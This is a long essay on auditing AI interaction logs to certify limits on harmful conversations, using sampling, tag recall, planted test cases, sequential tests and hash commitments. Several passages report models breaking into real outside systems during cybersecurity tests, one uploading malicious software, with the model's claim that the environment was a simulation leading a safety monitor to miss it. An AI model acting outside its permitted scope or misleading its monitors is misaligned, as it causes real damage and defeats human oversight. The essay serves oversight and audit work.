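Nobody keeps such a record of harmful conversations. No register lists them in advance, and often neither the user nor the developer recognises the harm. If someone had a trustworthy upper limit on the number of harmful conversations, the audit would hardly be necessary.

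The election count is easier to obtain because it counts the cards on which an error could occur, not the errors themselves, and the number of voters limits the number of cards. The equivalent for a log is a count of the interactions in which the harm could occur, which is sometimes available for structural tags. Suppose the harm is an agent posting to another company's website without permission. The log shows 200,000 posts, but the other company counted 200,500. The auditor can assume that all 500 missing posts were harmful, which leaves a limit of 500 harmful posts in the log, and certify the claim by reading a sample of 1,197 logged posts. If 1,000 or more posts were missing, no sample could certify the claim.

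For harm that consists only of text, the independent count would be close to the size of the whole log, so the auditor would again need 30,000 readings.

### When the recall is known

An auditor without an independent count could use the tags' recall instead. If at least 90% of harmful interactions are tagged and the claim is false, the tagged set must contain at least 900 of them. Ruling out 900 in 200,000 takes 665 readings, and the auditor doesn't need to read any of the untagged set.

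With *T* for the size of the tagged set and *H* for the harm limit, the sample size is about 3*T* / (recall × *H*). For the 2% tagged set:

| Lowest possible recall | Harmful interactions that must be in the tagged set if the claim is false | Interactions to read |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 598 |
| 90% | 900 | 665 |
| 50% | 500 | 1,197 |
| 10% | 100 | 5,990 |
| 2% | 20 | 29,956 |

In the last row, the tags are no better than picking 2% of the log at random, so they save nothing. Low recall reduces the saving much less than unknown recall does. In the rows above, even a tag that misses half of all harm cuts the work by 96%, provided the auditor can be sure it misses no more than that.

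### Planted test cases

An auditor can measure recall by planting test cases. The auditor writes or collects harmful interactions, runs them through the tagging software along with ordinary traffic, and counts how many of the planted cases it tags.

If recall is below 90%, the chance that the software tags all 36 planted cases is less than 0.9^36, or about 2.3%. The auditor can therefore keep the total risk to at most 5% by allowing 2.5% for being wrong about recall and 2.5% for an unlucky sample. The stricter limit on the sample raises the number of readings from 665 to 818, but the audit still takes less than 3% of the work of an untargeted one.

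The software must catch all 36 planted cases. A tag with a true recall of 95% would do that only about 16% of the time, and one with 99% about 70% of the time. Allowing one miss would require 54 cases.

Splitting the risk is simple but more cautious than necessary. A false claim passes only if the software catches every planted case *and* the sample misses all the harm. Conditions that make one of these likely make the other less likely, since a tag with poor recall will probably miss a planted case, and a tag with good recall puts more harm in the set the auditor samples. If the auditor treats the two checks as a single test, 598 readings are enough to keep the risk at 5%. In theory, three planted cases would work as well as 36, although the auditor would learn little about recall from them.

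Three test cases can't really replace 29,000 readings. The calculation implies that they can because it assumes the software is as likely to tag a real harmful interaction as a planted one. Suppose it tags every planted case but only a tenth of the real ones. A log with 1,000 harmful interactions would then pass the 818-reading audit about 66% of the time. Planting more cases of the same kind wouldn't reduce that figure.

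### Why planted cases may not resemble what the tags miss

Testers can plant only the harms they have thought of. They are likely to think of the same cases as the people who built the tagging software, so the test may omit the same harms that the software misses.

The incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests are a good example. In each test, the model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic acknowledges that it had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. So before the incidents, nobody would have planted a case like them.

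Anthropic later ran several of its monitors on records of three of the incidents. One was an offline monitor, which examines internal traffic after the fact. Another was the classifier behind "auto mode" in Claude Code, which blocks dangerous actions before the agent carries them out.

| Model in the incident | Actions the offline monitor flagged | Actions auto mode would have blocked |
|---|---|---|
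| Claude Mythos 5 | About 1% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 50% during the attack | 55% |
| An internal research model | Enough to flag the incident | 7% |

An earlier version of the offline monitor had caught 91% to 100% of staged attacks, but this version would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. In that incident, the model uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. The model's written reasoning repeatedly stated that the environment was a simulation, and the monitor accepted that claim. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, the share of flagged actions rose to about 50%. The monitor flagged the research model's incident, but would probably have missed it too if the model hadn't noticed the harm and described it.

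These failures are hard to reproduce with planted cases, because a person who writes a fake attack usually makes the bad intent clear enough for a reader to recognise. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model's stated belief that nothing was real was part of the fault and also hid it from the monitor.

The auditor must also measure recall at the end of the whole tagging process, because a later stage can discard true positives that an earlier one flagged. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the second stage of Anthropic's offline monitor cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true positives.

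Real incidents make better test cases than invented ones, but the auditor has only the incidents that somebody found. If the tags miss a harm, people may well have missed it too.

### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers face a similar problem when a court case requires them to hand over relevant documents from a large collection. They often use software to separate the documents that are probably relevant from the rest. To check what the software missed, they may read a random sample of the discarded pile. This is called an elusion test, and the share of discarded documents that are relevant is the elusion rate.

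Suppose a company has 1 million emails. The software selects 100,000, of which 80,000 are relevant, and discards the other 900,000. The lawyers read 1,500 discarded emails and find 15 relevant ones, or 1%. They estimate that the software missed about 9,000 relevant emails, which makes its recall about 90%. They can be 95% confident that the recall is at least about 85%.

The test works for the emails because relevant ones are common. In the AI log, if a sample of 1,500 untagged interactions contains no harmful ones, there could still be up to about 19,600 in the whole untagged set. If the tagged set contained 900 harmful interactions, recall could be from about 4% to 100%.

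A low elusion rate is therefore no evidence of good recall when harm is rare. If the tags caught 100 harmful interactions and missed 900, the elusion rate would be 0.009%, but the recall would be 10%. Proving a recall of 90% this way would be harder than auditing the log without tags. With 900 harmful interactions in the tagged set, the auditor would have to read about 293,600 untagged interactions to show that the untagged set contained fewer than 100 harmful ones.

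The two tasks also have different standards. Lawyers have to make a reasonable search, and a court may accept that some relevant documents stay in the discarded pile. A certificate that the log contains fewer than 1,000 harmful interactions has to cover the untagged interactions too. For that purpose, an elusion test is the untagged part of the equal-rate sample, and it needs the full 29,360 readings.

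### Wider tags

The auditor can make the tags over-inclusive so that they miss less harm. One way is to combine tags that fail in different ways. Auto mode would have missed most of the research model's actions, and the offline monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, but a tag that included anything either one flagged would have covered all three incidents.

The drawback is a larger tagged set. Anthropic doesn't run auto mode or its cyberattack classifiers during cybersecurity tests, because they would flag too much. Those classifiers flagged more than 40% of the model's turns in each of the three incidents, including many from before the model reached the internet. In a log made up of such tests, this tag would cover nearly every session and save almost nothing.

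Widening a tag isn't always worthwhile, even when it improves recall. A tag that covers 2% of the log and has a recall known to be at least 50% requires 1,197 readings, while one that covers 10% and has a recall known to be at least 95% requires 3,152. The narrower tag is better if the auditor can establish that its recall is at least 50%.

Wide tags are most useful when the auditor can't measure recall but can show that some traffic can't contain the harm. Suppose 40% of the log consists of automated status checks that no person reads and can't trigger any action. The auditor can leave them out and read about 18,000 interactions instead of 29,956. This saves only 40% of the work, but it doesn't depend on a classifier or test cases.

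### Narrower claims

The developer can also make a narrower claim, that the tagged set contains fewer than 1,000 harmful interactions. An auditor can certify this by reading 598 tagged interactions, regardless of how many harmful ones the tags missed.

This is useful if the set means something to people outside the company. "Fewer than 1,000 unauthorised deletions among the sessions in which an agent called a deletion tool" is a clear claim about a known risk. "Fewer than 1,000 harmful interactions among those our classifier flagged" is much weaker, because a classifier that flagged nothing would make it true. A developer could also move harm out of the tagged set on purpose.

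People may still read a narrow claim as a broad one. Anthropic's 0.01% figure for Fable 5.1 covers only what the company's monitoring caught, but someone could easily repeat it as the rate for the whole model.

To discourage this, the auditor could publish a separate limit for the untagged set. If 598 tagged readings and 1,000 untagged readings were all clean, the certificate would give a limit of 1,000 harmful interactions for the tagged set and about 29,300 for the untagged set. A developer might not welcome the second figure, but without it a reader could assume the untagged set was safe.

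### Contractor traffic with no tags

Anthropic's eleven-month gap on its contractor platforms is an extreme case of incomplete tags, because one setting turned off both the classifiers' blocking and the logging of what they flagged. The Next Web puts the traffic at around 133 million exchanges.

Recall on this traffic was therefore zero, however well the classifiers had performed in tests. Planted cases would have exposed the fault only if someone had sent them through the contractor platforms. Anthropic was unlikely to do that, because it hadn't considered these platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 risk report. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and now believes other gaps of this kind are more likely than it had thought.

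Anthropic had kept the transcripts, so an auditor could still have sampled them without using the tags. Ruling out a harmful rate of 1 in 10,000 would have taken the usual 29,956 readings, but at that rate there could be 13,300 harmful exchanges. Ruling out 1,000 harmful exchanges would have taken about 398,000 readings.

Anthropic instead relied on Claude Sonnet 5's search of the transcripts. Of the 378 flagged transcripts that came from testers' deliberate attacks, staff read only 30. They found no clear misuse in those 30, but at 95% confidence, up to 34 of the 378 could still contain misuse. This matters because, as The Next Web reports, Anthropic concedes that one of its vendors could probably have hired someone planning an attack as a tester. The published accounts don't mention a random sample of the transcripts that Sonnet 5 did not flag.

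Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real danger, partly because most of the conversations were short. As ai.rud.is summarises the argument, serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks. If so, an auditor could use the length and number of conversations as a structural tag and set aside everyone who had only a few short ones. But thezvi thinks one exchange could be enough for someone stuck on a single step. The tag's recall would depend on which view is right, and an auditor can't determine that from the log.

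### A search that missed an incident

Anthropic began its first search for break-ins on 23 July 2026 and covered roughly 141,000 transcripts, according to its post on the first three incidents. The company published those incidents a week later.

Anthropic had used AI agents to save time finding the transcripts that belonged in the scan, and the agents missed the set containing the fourth incident, which dated from January 2026. In a later letter, the office of Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic could not affirm this. It came across the missing set in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

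The error occurred before anyone looked for harm. In election terms, a batch was missing from the manifest, and there was no independent count to reveal it. Anthropic might have found the gap by keeping a separate record of which test runs had a working internet connection, but it believed that none was connected.

In the second search, software looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million of roughly 481 million transcripts (about 1.9%) for Claude to review. The tag is deliberately broad because a model can hardly break into an outside system without using some kind of address.

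The four known incidents can serve as test cases for the search, which found all of them again. If its recall were 47%, it would find all four about 5% of the time (0.47^4 ≈ 0.05), so this result supports a recall of at least about 47% at 95% confidence. Showing a recall of at least 90% with the same confidence would have taken 29 known incidents, all found again.

The search also found no new incidents of similar severity, which is further evidence. If there were two more incidents, each as easy to find as the known four, the chance of finding all four and missing both others would be at most about 2%, whatever the recall. So if any unknown incidents are as easy to find as the known ones, there is probably no more than one.

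Undiscovered incidents may not resemble the four known ones, which all happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic knew about those four when it designed the second search. An incident in another kind of test might leave different traces. If the model's reasoning made the activity look like a harmless simulation, Claude might pass over the transcript in review, as the offline monitor did with most of Mythos 5's actions. The 47% figure doesn't apply to incidents like these, and recall for them could be close to zero.

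Reading a random sample of the discarded transcripts wouldn't solve the problem, because the incidents are too rare. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about 1 in 120 million. To certify that the 472 million discarded transcripts contain fewer than ten incidents, people would have to read about 122 million of them.

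## Using tags to guide the sample without relying on them

An auditor can use tags to decide which interactions to sample more heavily, while still giving every interaction some chance of being chosen. If the tags are poor, the auditor has to read more interactions, but the conclusion is still valid.

### A known chance for every interaction

Suppose the auditor makes half the draws from the whole log of 10 million and the other half from the 200,000 tagged interactions. On any one draw, an untagged interaction has a 1 in 20 million chance of being selected, half its chance under uniform sampling. A tagged interaction can be drawn in either half, so its chance is about 1 in 392,000, or 25.5 times its chance under uniform sampling.

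Tagged harm is therefore overrepresented in the sample. To correct for this, the auditor weights each harmful interaction by the inverse of its chance of selection. In a sample of 10,000 draws, an untagged interaction has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of appearing, so each untagged harmful interaction found counts as about 2,000, and each tagged one counts as about 39. On average, the weighted total equals the true number of harmful interactions, however poor the tags are, as long as every interaction has some chance of selection.

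The tags' recall affects how far a single estimate is likely to be from the truth. If the log contains 500 harmful interactions and the auditor makes 10,000 draws, the typical error (the standard error) is:

| Share of the harm that is tagged | Typical error, half-and-half sample | Typical error, uniform sample |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 140 | 707 |
| 90% | 343 | 707 |
| 50% | 714 | 707 |
| 0% | 1,000 | 707 |

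Good tags cut the error by four-fifths, and useless ones raise it by about 40%. The break-even point is a recall of about 50%.

An estimate that is right on average can still be badly wrong in a particular audit. If all 500 harmful interactions are untagged, about 78% of samples will contain none of them and give an estimate of zero. The rest will give an estimate of 2,000 or more. An auditor who wants to certify a limit therefore needs a test that allows for harm the sample missed.

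### How content platforms measure prevalence

Social media companies use samples like this to estimate prevalence, the share of views that go to content breaking their rules. Pinterest selects posts with probability proportional to their views multiplied by a risk score from its safety models. According to Dobi and colleagues, it adds a small constant to every score so that low-scoring posts can still be selected, and it gives posts without a score a typical one, such as the day's median. Using the scores raised the share of violating posts in the sample by 6 to 11 times across three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone.

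Dobi and colleagues also tested the method on 300,000 simulated posts, of which 0.5% broke the rules. With 10,000 draws, using the scores made the confidence interval about 46% narrower. Squaring the scores narrowed it by roughly another 15%, but raising them to the fourth power made it 2.9 times as wide as using them unchanged. Making the scores less accurate widened the interval by 27% and then by 63%, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average.

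Meta samples some parts of its platforms more heavily than others. Meta's *Prevalence*, updated in March 2025, describes drawing more views from Groups than from Feed if violations are more common in Groups. When violations are very rare, Meta finds too few to estimate a rate and publishes only an upper limit, such as 0.04% for terrorist propaganda. That limit is four times the rate in the running example. A uniform sample with no violations would need about 7,500 views to support it.

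Meta doesn't sample every part of its platforms for every type of violation. The parts it covers account for more than 90% of views on Facebook and Instagram, and it leaves out private messages. The estimates therefore can't set a limit on violations across all content, however large the samples are.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) also reports that about 91% of enforcement actions on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct in the first half of 2026. These precision figures don't cover violations that Meta missed.

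Changes in labelling can look like changes in prevalence. On Instagram, the estimated prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers work.

Pinterest uses an AI model to label most of its samples, and people check some of the labels. For rare violations, Dobi and colleagues worry more about false alarms than misses. If 0.1% of views are violations and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are wrong. In the log of 10 million, the same error rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms, compared with at most 1,000 real cases. People would have to check every flag in the sample before the auditor could use the result.

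### Certifying the limit with a mixed sample

To certify that the log contains fewer than 1,000 harmful interactions, an auditor who knows nothing about the tags' recall has to allow for all 1,000 being untagged. In that case, each draw in the half-and-half design has only a 0.00005 probability of finding harm, because half the draws go to the tagged set, which contains none. The auditor needs about 59,900 draws to have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful interaction, compared with 29,956 for a uniform sample.

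Requiring a clean sample would also make the audit reject many true claims. If the log had only 100 harmful interactions, all tagged, the sample would include about 15 of them on average. The auditor needs a rule that allows some tagged harm and uses the sample to estimate how much there is.

### Combining evidence from the tagged and untagged sets

Tags become useful when the log contains a fair amount of harm and most of it is tagged. Suppose there are 500 harmful interactions, all tagged, and the limit is still 1,000. The claim is true, but a uniform sample large enough to support it will almost certainly contain some harm. The auditor would need to read about 194,400 uniformly sampled interactions, and allow up to 12 harmful ones, to have an 80% chance of certifying the claim at a 5% risk limit.

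If the auditor knew that the tagged set contained exactly 500 harmful interactions, they would only need to check whether the untagged set contained another 500. A clean sample of about 58,700 untagged interactions would rule that out. But reading all 200,000 tagged interactions to get the exact number would bring the total to about 258,700, which is more than the uniform sample.

Sampling the tagged set takes much less reading. The auditor could read 6,800 tagged interactions and 57,600 untagged ones, and certify the claim only if at most 20 of the tagged ones and none of the untagged ones are harmful. This takes 64,400 readings, a third of the uniform sample, for about the same chance of success.

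The risk limit has to hold for every possible division of harmful interactions between the two sets (the *strata*, in statistical terms). If the log contains 1,000 harmful interactions, the division most likely to lead to certifying the false claim is about 600 tagged and 400 untagged. The tagged sample has about a 52% chance of passing, and the untagged sample about 9.5%. Both have to pass, so the chance of certifying the false claim is 0.52 × 0.095, or about 5%.

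Poor tags can't push that risk above 5%, but they make the audit more likely to reject a true claim. If the log contains 500 harmful interactions, the chances of certification are:

| Share of the harm that is tagged | Stratified sample, 64,400 readings | Uniform sample, 194,400 readings |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 81% | 82% |
| 90% | 67% | 82% |
| 80% | 53% | 82% |
| 50% | 23% | 82% |

The auditor could allow one harmful interaction in the untagged sample as well. Even if the tagged harm were known exactly, this would raise the number of untagged interactions to read from 58,700 to about 93,000.

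Election auditors also combine evidence from different groups of ballots. When only some ballots have a record for each card, a hybrid audit can use a different method for each group. In a 2018 pilot in Kalamazoo, Michigan, a stratified method called SUITE gave a measured risk of 3.7%. Stark calculates that ONEAudit, which treats all the cards as one population, would have given 2% from the same data. The strength of the evidence can therefore depend on how auditors combine it, even when they read the same ballots.

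### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

In the designs so far, the auditor decides the sample size in advance and can't keep drawing after an unlucky result. A sequential test lets the auditor check the evidence after every draw and stop as soon as it is sufficient. *RiLACS* notes that most methods for risk-limiting audits since about 2009 have worked this way.

The test is like a series of bets. The auditor starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets that the harmful rate is below 1 in 10,000. Each harmless interaction increases the money slightly, and each harmful one reduces it. The odds are set so that the auditor can't expect to make a profit if the developer's claim is false. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the money ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The auditor certifies the claim if the money reaches 20 units, so the risk of certifying a false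 claim is at most 5%, however many times the auditor checks.

A clean-sample rule is the boldest possible bet. The money reaches 20 units after 29,956 harmless readings, but a single harmful one wipes it out. More cautious bets grow more slowly and can survive some harm. The table shows three ways to bet on a uniform sample from the log:

| Bet | Readings needed if no harm turns up | Effect of each harmful interaction | If the log contains 100 harmful interactions | If the log contains 500 |
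|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake everything | 29,956 | The audit fails | Certifies 74% of the time | Certifies 22% of the time |
| Suited to 100 harmful interactions | 33,300 | About 25,600 more readings | About 44,700 readings on average | Certifies about half the time |
| Suited to 500 harmful interactions | 59,900 | About 13,900 more readings | About 69,600 readings on average | About 195,000 readings on average |

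Where the table gives an average, the audit will eventually certify the claim if the auditor keeps drawing. With 500 harmful interactions, the average is about the size of the fixed sample of 194,400, which fails almost a fifth of the time.

The auditor must place each bet before seeing the next interaction, but can base it on everything read so far. An auditor who finds more harm than expected can therefore bet more cautiously without invalidating the test. Continuing after the money has reached 20 units doesn't increase the risk either.

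### Weighted sampling in financial audits

*Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) explains that financial auditors commonly sample accounts with probability proportional to their reported dollar value, because a larger account can contain a larger error. Election auditors adapted this method to batches of ballots, sampling them in proportion to the largest error each could contain.

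Shekhar and Xu combine this kind of weighting with sequential tests. Their auditor estimates the share of a company's total reported value that is misstated, updating a confidence interval for that share after each draw and stopping when the interval is narrow enough. As with the log, each transaction's weight depends on its chance of selection. A transaction that accounts for 2% of the total value but had a 1% chance of selection counts double.

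In the ideal design, each transaction's chance of selection would be proportional to the amount by which it is misstated. Every draw would then give the exact total misstatement. Nobody knows those amounts in advance, but an AI system might predict them. Shekhar and Xu consider two ways to use its predictions.

The first is to sample in proportion to the predicted misstatement. This requires a known limit on how wrong the predictions can be. If the system gives a badly misstated transaction a score close to zero, the transaction will rarely be drawn but will have a very large weight when it is. To allow for this, the auditor has to make very cautious bets, which lengthens the audit. An untagged harmful interaction creates the same problem in a log. To rule it out, the auditor would have to know that no harmful interaction has a very low score, which amounts to knowing the tags' recall.

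The second way, called a *control variate*, uses the predictions to adjust the results without changing which transactions the auditor draws. If the drawn transactions have higher scores than average, and high scores have gone with large misstatements so far, the auditor adjusts the estimate downwards. The auditor uses earlier draws to set the size of this adjustment, and reduces it towards zero if the scores prove uninformative. The technique needs no guarantee that the scores are accurate.

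Shekhar and Xu tested their methods on simulated sets of 200 large and small transactions. They aimed for a 95% confidence range no more than 5 percentage points wide. In 500 trials, uniform sampling with the basic test required the auditor to read practically all 200 transactions, while sampling by value often let the audit stop much earlier. Using predictions known to be within 10% of the truth reduced the reading further.

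Another experiment used records of house sales in King County, Washington, with misstatements generated by a machine-learning model. Predictions from a single decision tree had a correlation of about 0.71 with the misstatements, and those from a group of ten trees had one of about 0.82. Control variates reduced the number of transactions to audit in both cases, and the reduction was larger when the correlation was higher.

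These correlations are far higher than a tag can have with rare harm. In the running example, even a tag that covers 2% of the log and catches all 1,000 harmful interactions has a correlation with harm of only 0.07, because 995 in every 1,000 tagged interactions are harmless. A control variate reduces the variance by at most the square of the correlation, which is about 0.5% here. Using the same tag to choose what to read reduces the typical error by four-fifths. For rare harm, tags are therefore much more useful for guiding the sample than for adjusting the results.

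### Correcting an AI model's labels

An AI model could instead label the whole log, with people checking a random sample of its labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, present a general method for this. To estimate a rate, the auditor calculates

average of the model's labels over the whole log − average of (model's label − human label) in the sample.

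The second term corrects for the model's mistakes. If the model flags 3% of the log but the sample shows that this is 1 percentage point too high, the estimate is 2%. The estimate is right on average even if the model is poor, because people check a random sample of its labels.

Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the method to several scientific datasets. To show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 human labels with the model's predictions and 449 without them. A study of protein structure needed 316 labels instead of 799. In a study of health insurance, the predictions reduced the number only from 6,653 to 5,569.

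The outcomes in these studies were far more common than 1 in 10,000. Suppose a model that labels the log catches 90% of the 1,000 harmful interactions but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. The false alarms make the correction term about 100 times as variable as the human labels alone, so the estimate is about ten times less precise for the same number of readings. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this loss of precision by giving poor predictions less influence, so the estimate should be no worse than one that ignores them. In this example, however, the predictions would reduce the number of readings needed by less than 1% at best.

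A more precise model would improve the estimate but could also give false reassurance. Suppose the model never raises a false alarm but catches only 100 of the 1,000 harmful interactions. A sample of 10,000 has about a 41% chance of containing none of the 900 that the model missed. In that case, the model's labels would all match the human readers' labels, and the standard formula would give an estimate of about 100 harmful interactions, with a margin of error of about 20.

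The standard formula is an approximation that works when the sample contains enough mistakes to measure. Angelopoulos and colleagues also provide intervals that don't rely on it. But no valid interval can rule out 1,000 missed interactions from a few thousand clean readings, so the auditor would still need a sample of about 30,000.

### Checking the developer's own verdicts

A developer may already have a verdict of "harmful" or "harmless" for every interaction, from its own staff or software. These verdicts correspond to cast-vote records, and an auditor can check them the way a comparison audit checks those records against the cards. Ek and colleagues specify that the records must be final before the audit starts, so that nobody can correct them after learning which ones the auditors have drawn.

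The auditor can count the interactions marked "harmful" against the limit, as with harm that a developer discloses before the audit. False alarms among them would only lower the true total. If the developer has marked 500, the auditor has to rule out another 500 among those marked "harmless", which takes about 59,900 clean readings, fewer than the 64,400 for the stratified sample. The log is certain to pass if the developer has found all the harm.

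The auditor has to draw the 59,900 readings from all 9,999,500 interactions marked "harmless", because the developer could have missed harm anywhere. If the developer had found only 450 of the 500 harmful interactions, the auditor would need a clean sample of about 54,500, and the chance of getting one would be about 76%.

The method that Ek and colleagues propose for elections treats every mismatch as evidence against the reported result, including those that support it. This would work poorly for a log. Suppose a cautious developer marks 900 interactions as harmful, but 600 of them are harmless and the log contains no other harm. The true total is 300, well below the limit. But with 900 marked, 100 mistakes could make the claim false if they were all harmful interactions that the developer missed. A test that counted all mismatches would count 600 and fail to certify the claim.

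Counting only misses avoids this, but the auditor would still have to rule out 100 of them, which takes about 299,500 readings. Reading the 900 marked interactions first would require far fewer readings overall. The auditor would find that only 300 are harmful, leaving 700 misses to rule out, which takes about 42,800 further readings.

### Asking the model again

The methods above all concern harm already in the log. A different approach is to send a model the same query many times and estimate how likely it is to give a harmful answer. This estimate describes the model's behaviour on that query, whereas the number of harmful interactions in a log also depends on what users asked and which answers they happened to get.

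In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 313 harmful queries. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the queries when it answered each one once, choosing the most likely word at every step. When it answered each query 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

To avoid generating so many answers, the researchers altered each model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They sampled from this version and weighted each answer by the original model's probability of giving it divided by the unsafe version's. Like inverse-probability weighting, this correction requires the unsafe version to have some chance of producing every answer the original could give. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed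 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a query could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, even when the rewording wasn't meant to get around the safeguards. An estimate for one version of a query therefore can't be applied to the many other versions that users send. The researchers could use estimates from one set of queries to predict the average and worst-case risk on new ones, but this is a forecast of the model's behavior, not a count of the harmful answers in a log.

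## When the developer supplies the tags and the logs

Mixed and sequential samples stay valid even when the tags are poor, as long as the log contains every harmful interaction and a reader would recognise each one. But an outside auditor usually gets both the log and the tags from the developer, who wants the claim to pass.

### What the auditor takes on trust

The auditor relies on the developer for a complete log, unaltered entries and honest tags.

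Suppose the system handled 10,050,000 interactions but the log holds only 10 million. An auditor who reads 29,956 of the logged interactions and finds no harm can certify that the log contains fewer than 1,000 harmful ones, but the 50,000 missing interactions could all be harmful. To certify the system as well as the log, the auditor would have to show that fewer than 1,000 interactions are missing, or 1 in 10,000.

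If someone has altered the entries, a harmful interaction may have the right chance of selection but look harmless when the auditor reads it. Reading more of the log doesn't help. Election officials face the same problem with forged ballots, which is why they need a separate compliance audit. Redaction that hides the words showing the harm can have a similar effect without deceit.

Dishonest tags harm an audit only if the auditor relies on them. An auditor who samples the whole log at an equal rate can ignore the tags but loses the efficiency of targeted sampling.

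| What fails | Effect on the certificate | What could repair it |
|---|---|---|
| The log is incomplete | It may be true of the log and false of the system | An independent count of interactions |
| Someone has altered the entries | It describes text that users may never have seen | Copies held by outsiders, or fingerprints taken before anyone had a reason to alter the entries |
| The tags are dishonest | A targeted sample supports a claim about the tagged set only | An equal-rate sample of the whole log, or tags that the auditor computes |

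### Errors that help the developer

An auditor can allow for a classifier that misses harm at random. If it missed 10% of harmful interactions last year, and neither it nor the traffic has changed much, it will probably miss about 10% this year. The auditor can't assume this if the labeller gains from leaving harm untagged, because the miss rate can then rise when there is more harm to hide.

The 2% tagged set from the earlier example had a recall of 90% when it was measured last year. The auditor reads 665 tagged interactions and certifies the claim if none is harmful. This year the log contains 1,500 harmful interactions, so the claim is false. If recall is still 90%, the auditor has about a 1% chance of certifying it. If the developer has tagged only 100 of the harmful interactions, the chance is about 72%.

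A tag can come to undercount harm without anyone lying. Developers adjust classifiers to reduce false alarms for their reviewers, and people are unlikely to object much to a change that also lowers the count of harm. A team that tries several reasonable definitions of a tag and keeps the one that flags the least has biased the tag.

Known test cases have the same weakness, since a labeller can do well on them and badly elsewhere. The auditor therefore has to plant cases that the developer can't tell from real traffic, and run them through the same version of the software that tagged the log. Results also need to expire. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors with access to confidential information check the safety claims of leading AI developers. It recommends that each finding state the conditions it depends on and lapse when they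 no longer hold.

In an election, the independent count protects against both malicious and accidental omissions. Recall is an average over past cases, so it does not provide this protection.

### Committing first and drawing afterwards

A developer who learns which interactions the auditor has drawn needs to falsify very few of them. If the log contains 1,000 harmful interactions, a sample of 29,956 will include about three, and altering those three would produce a clean sample. A developer who has to commit to the log before the draw can't know which interactions will be drawn, and would have to alter about 900 of the 1,000 to have a 74% chance of passing.

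Colorado's election audits provide a model for this. The Secretary of State publishes hash values, or digital fingerprints, for the counties' ballot manifests and cast-vote records. Changing a single character of a file changes its hash, and finding another file with the same hash is practically impossible. For the 2025 election, the public dice roll produced the starting number 54023377576816319259, according to the Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025). The state's software is open source, so anyone can enter this number and repeat the selection of ballots.

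The protection comes from the order of the steps. If the hashes are public before the dice roll, nobody can know which records will face a check while it is still possible to change them. For an AI log, the same order would be:

1. The developer closes the log for a given period and publishes a hash that covers every entry and its tags.
2. The auditor and the developer roll dice in public, or use a public source of random numbers that neither controls.
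3. Software turns the result into a list of entries to read.
4. The developer hands over those entries, and the auditor checks each one against the published hash.
5. The auditor counts a drawn entry as harmful if the developer can't produce it or if it doesn't match.

In step 4, the auditor can check one entry without seeing the others. The developer hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left. To prove that an entry belongs to a log of 10 million, the developer reveals that entry and about 24 intermediate hashes. The developer must also mix a random value into each entry before hashing it. Otherwise someone could guess a short message, such as "post", and confirm the guess by computing its hash.

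Step 5 is strict, because under the clean-sample rule one lost entry is enough to fail the audit. But without this step, the developer could easily hide an entry by losing it.

Fixing the tags at the same time stops the developer from relabelling interactions after the draw, but it doesn't make the tags accurate. The hash also can't reveal anything the developer left out of the log or altered before publishing the hash, because it only shows whether the log has changed since then.

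More frequent commitments narrow this gap. If the developer publishes a hash every night, any falsification has to happen before a complaint or a news report shows which interactions matter. For a log that takes a year to reach 10 million entries, the auditor would read about 82 a day. The developer could keep only the 0.3% of entries that the auditor has drawn and delete the rest as usual. But even hourly commitments can't detect interactions that the software never recorded.

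### Independent counts of AI interactions

To find missing entries, the auditor needs a record that somebody else keeps, or at least one that the developer has a strong reason to keep accurately. Four sources look promising:

| Source | What it can bound | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records | The total traffic of customers who pay by use, often separately for each model | They don't cover free users or flat-rate subscribers, and bills usually count tokens (pieces of words) instead of interactions |
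| Network or cloud records | The total number of requests, including the developer's internal use | One interaction can involve many requests, and the records aren't independent if the developer owns the data centre |
| Customers' own copies | The total for those customers | Many customers keep no copies or won't share them |
| Tool providers' records | A structural tag, such as posts to a particular website | They cover only tools that other companies run |

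A developer loses money if it leaves interactions off its bills, so billing records are likely to include traffic that is missing from the log. Customers' copies are the only source of the four that can also expose altered text, because they contain the words the customer received.

None of these sources sets an upper limit on a category of harm that consists only of text. A cloud provider can count requests without knowing whether any led to dangerous advice. A customer could count the harm in its own copies, but this would cover only that customer. Complaints can't supply the upper limit the auditor needs, because they show only the minimum amount of harm.

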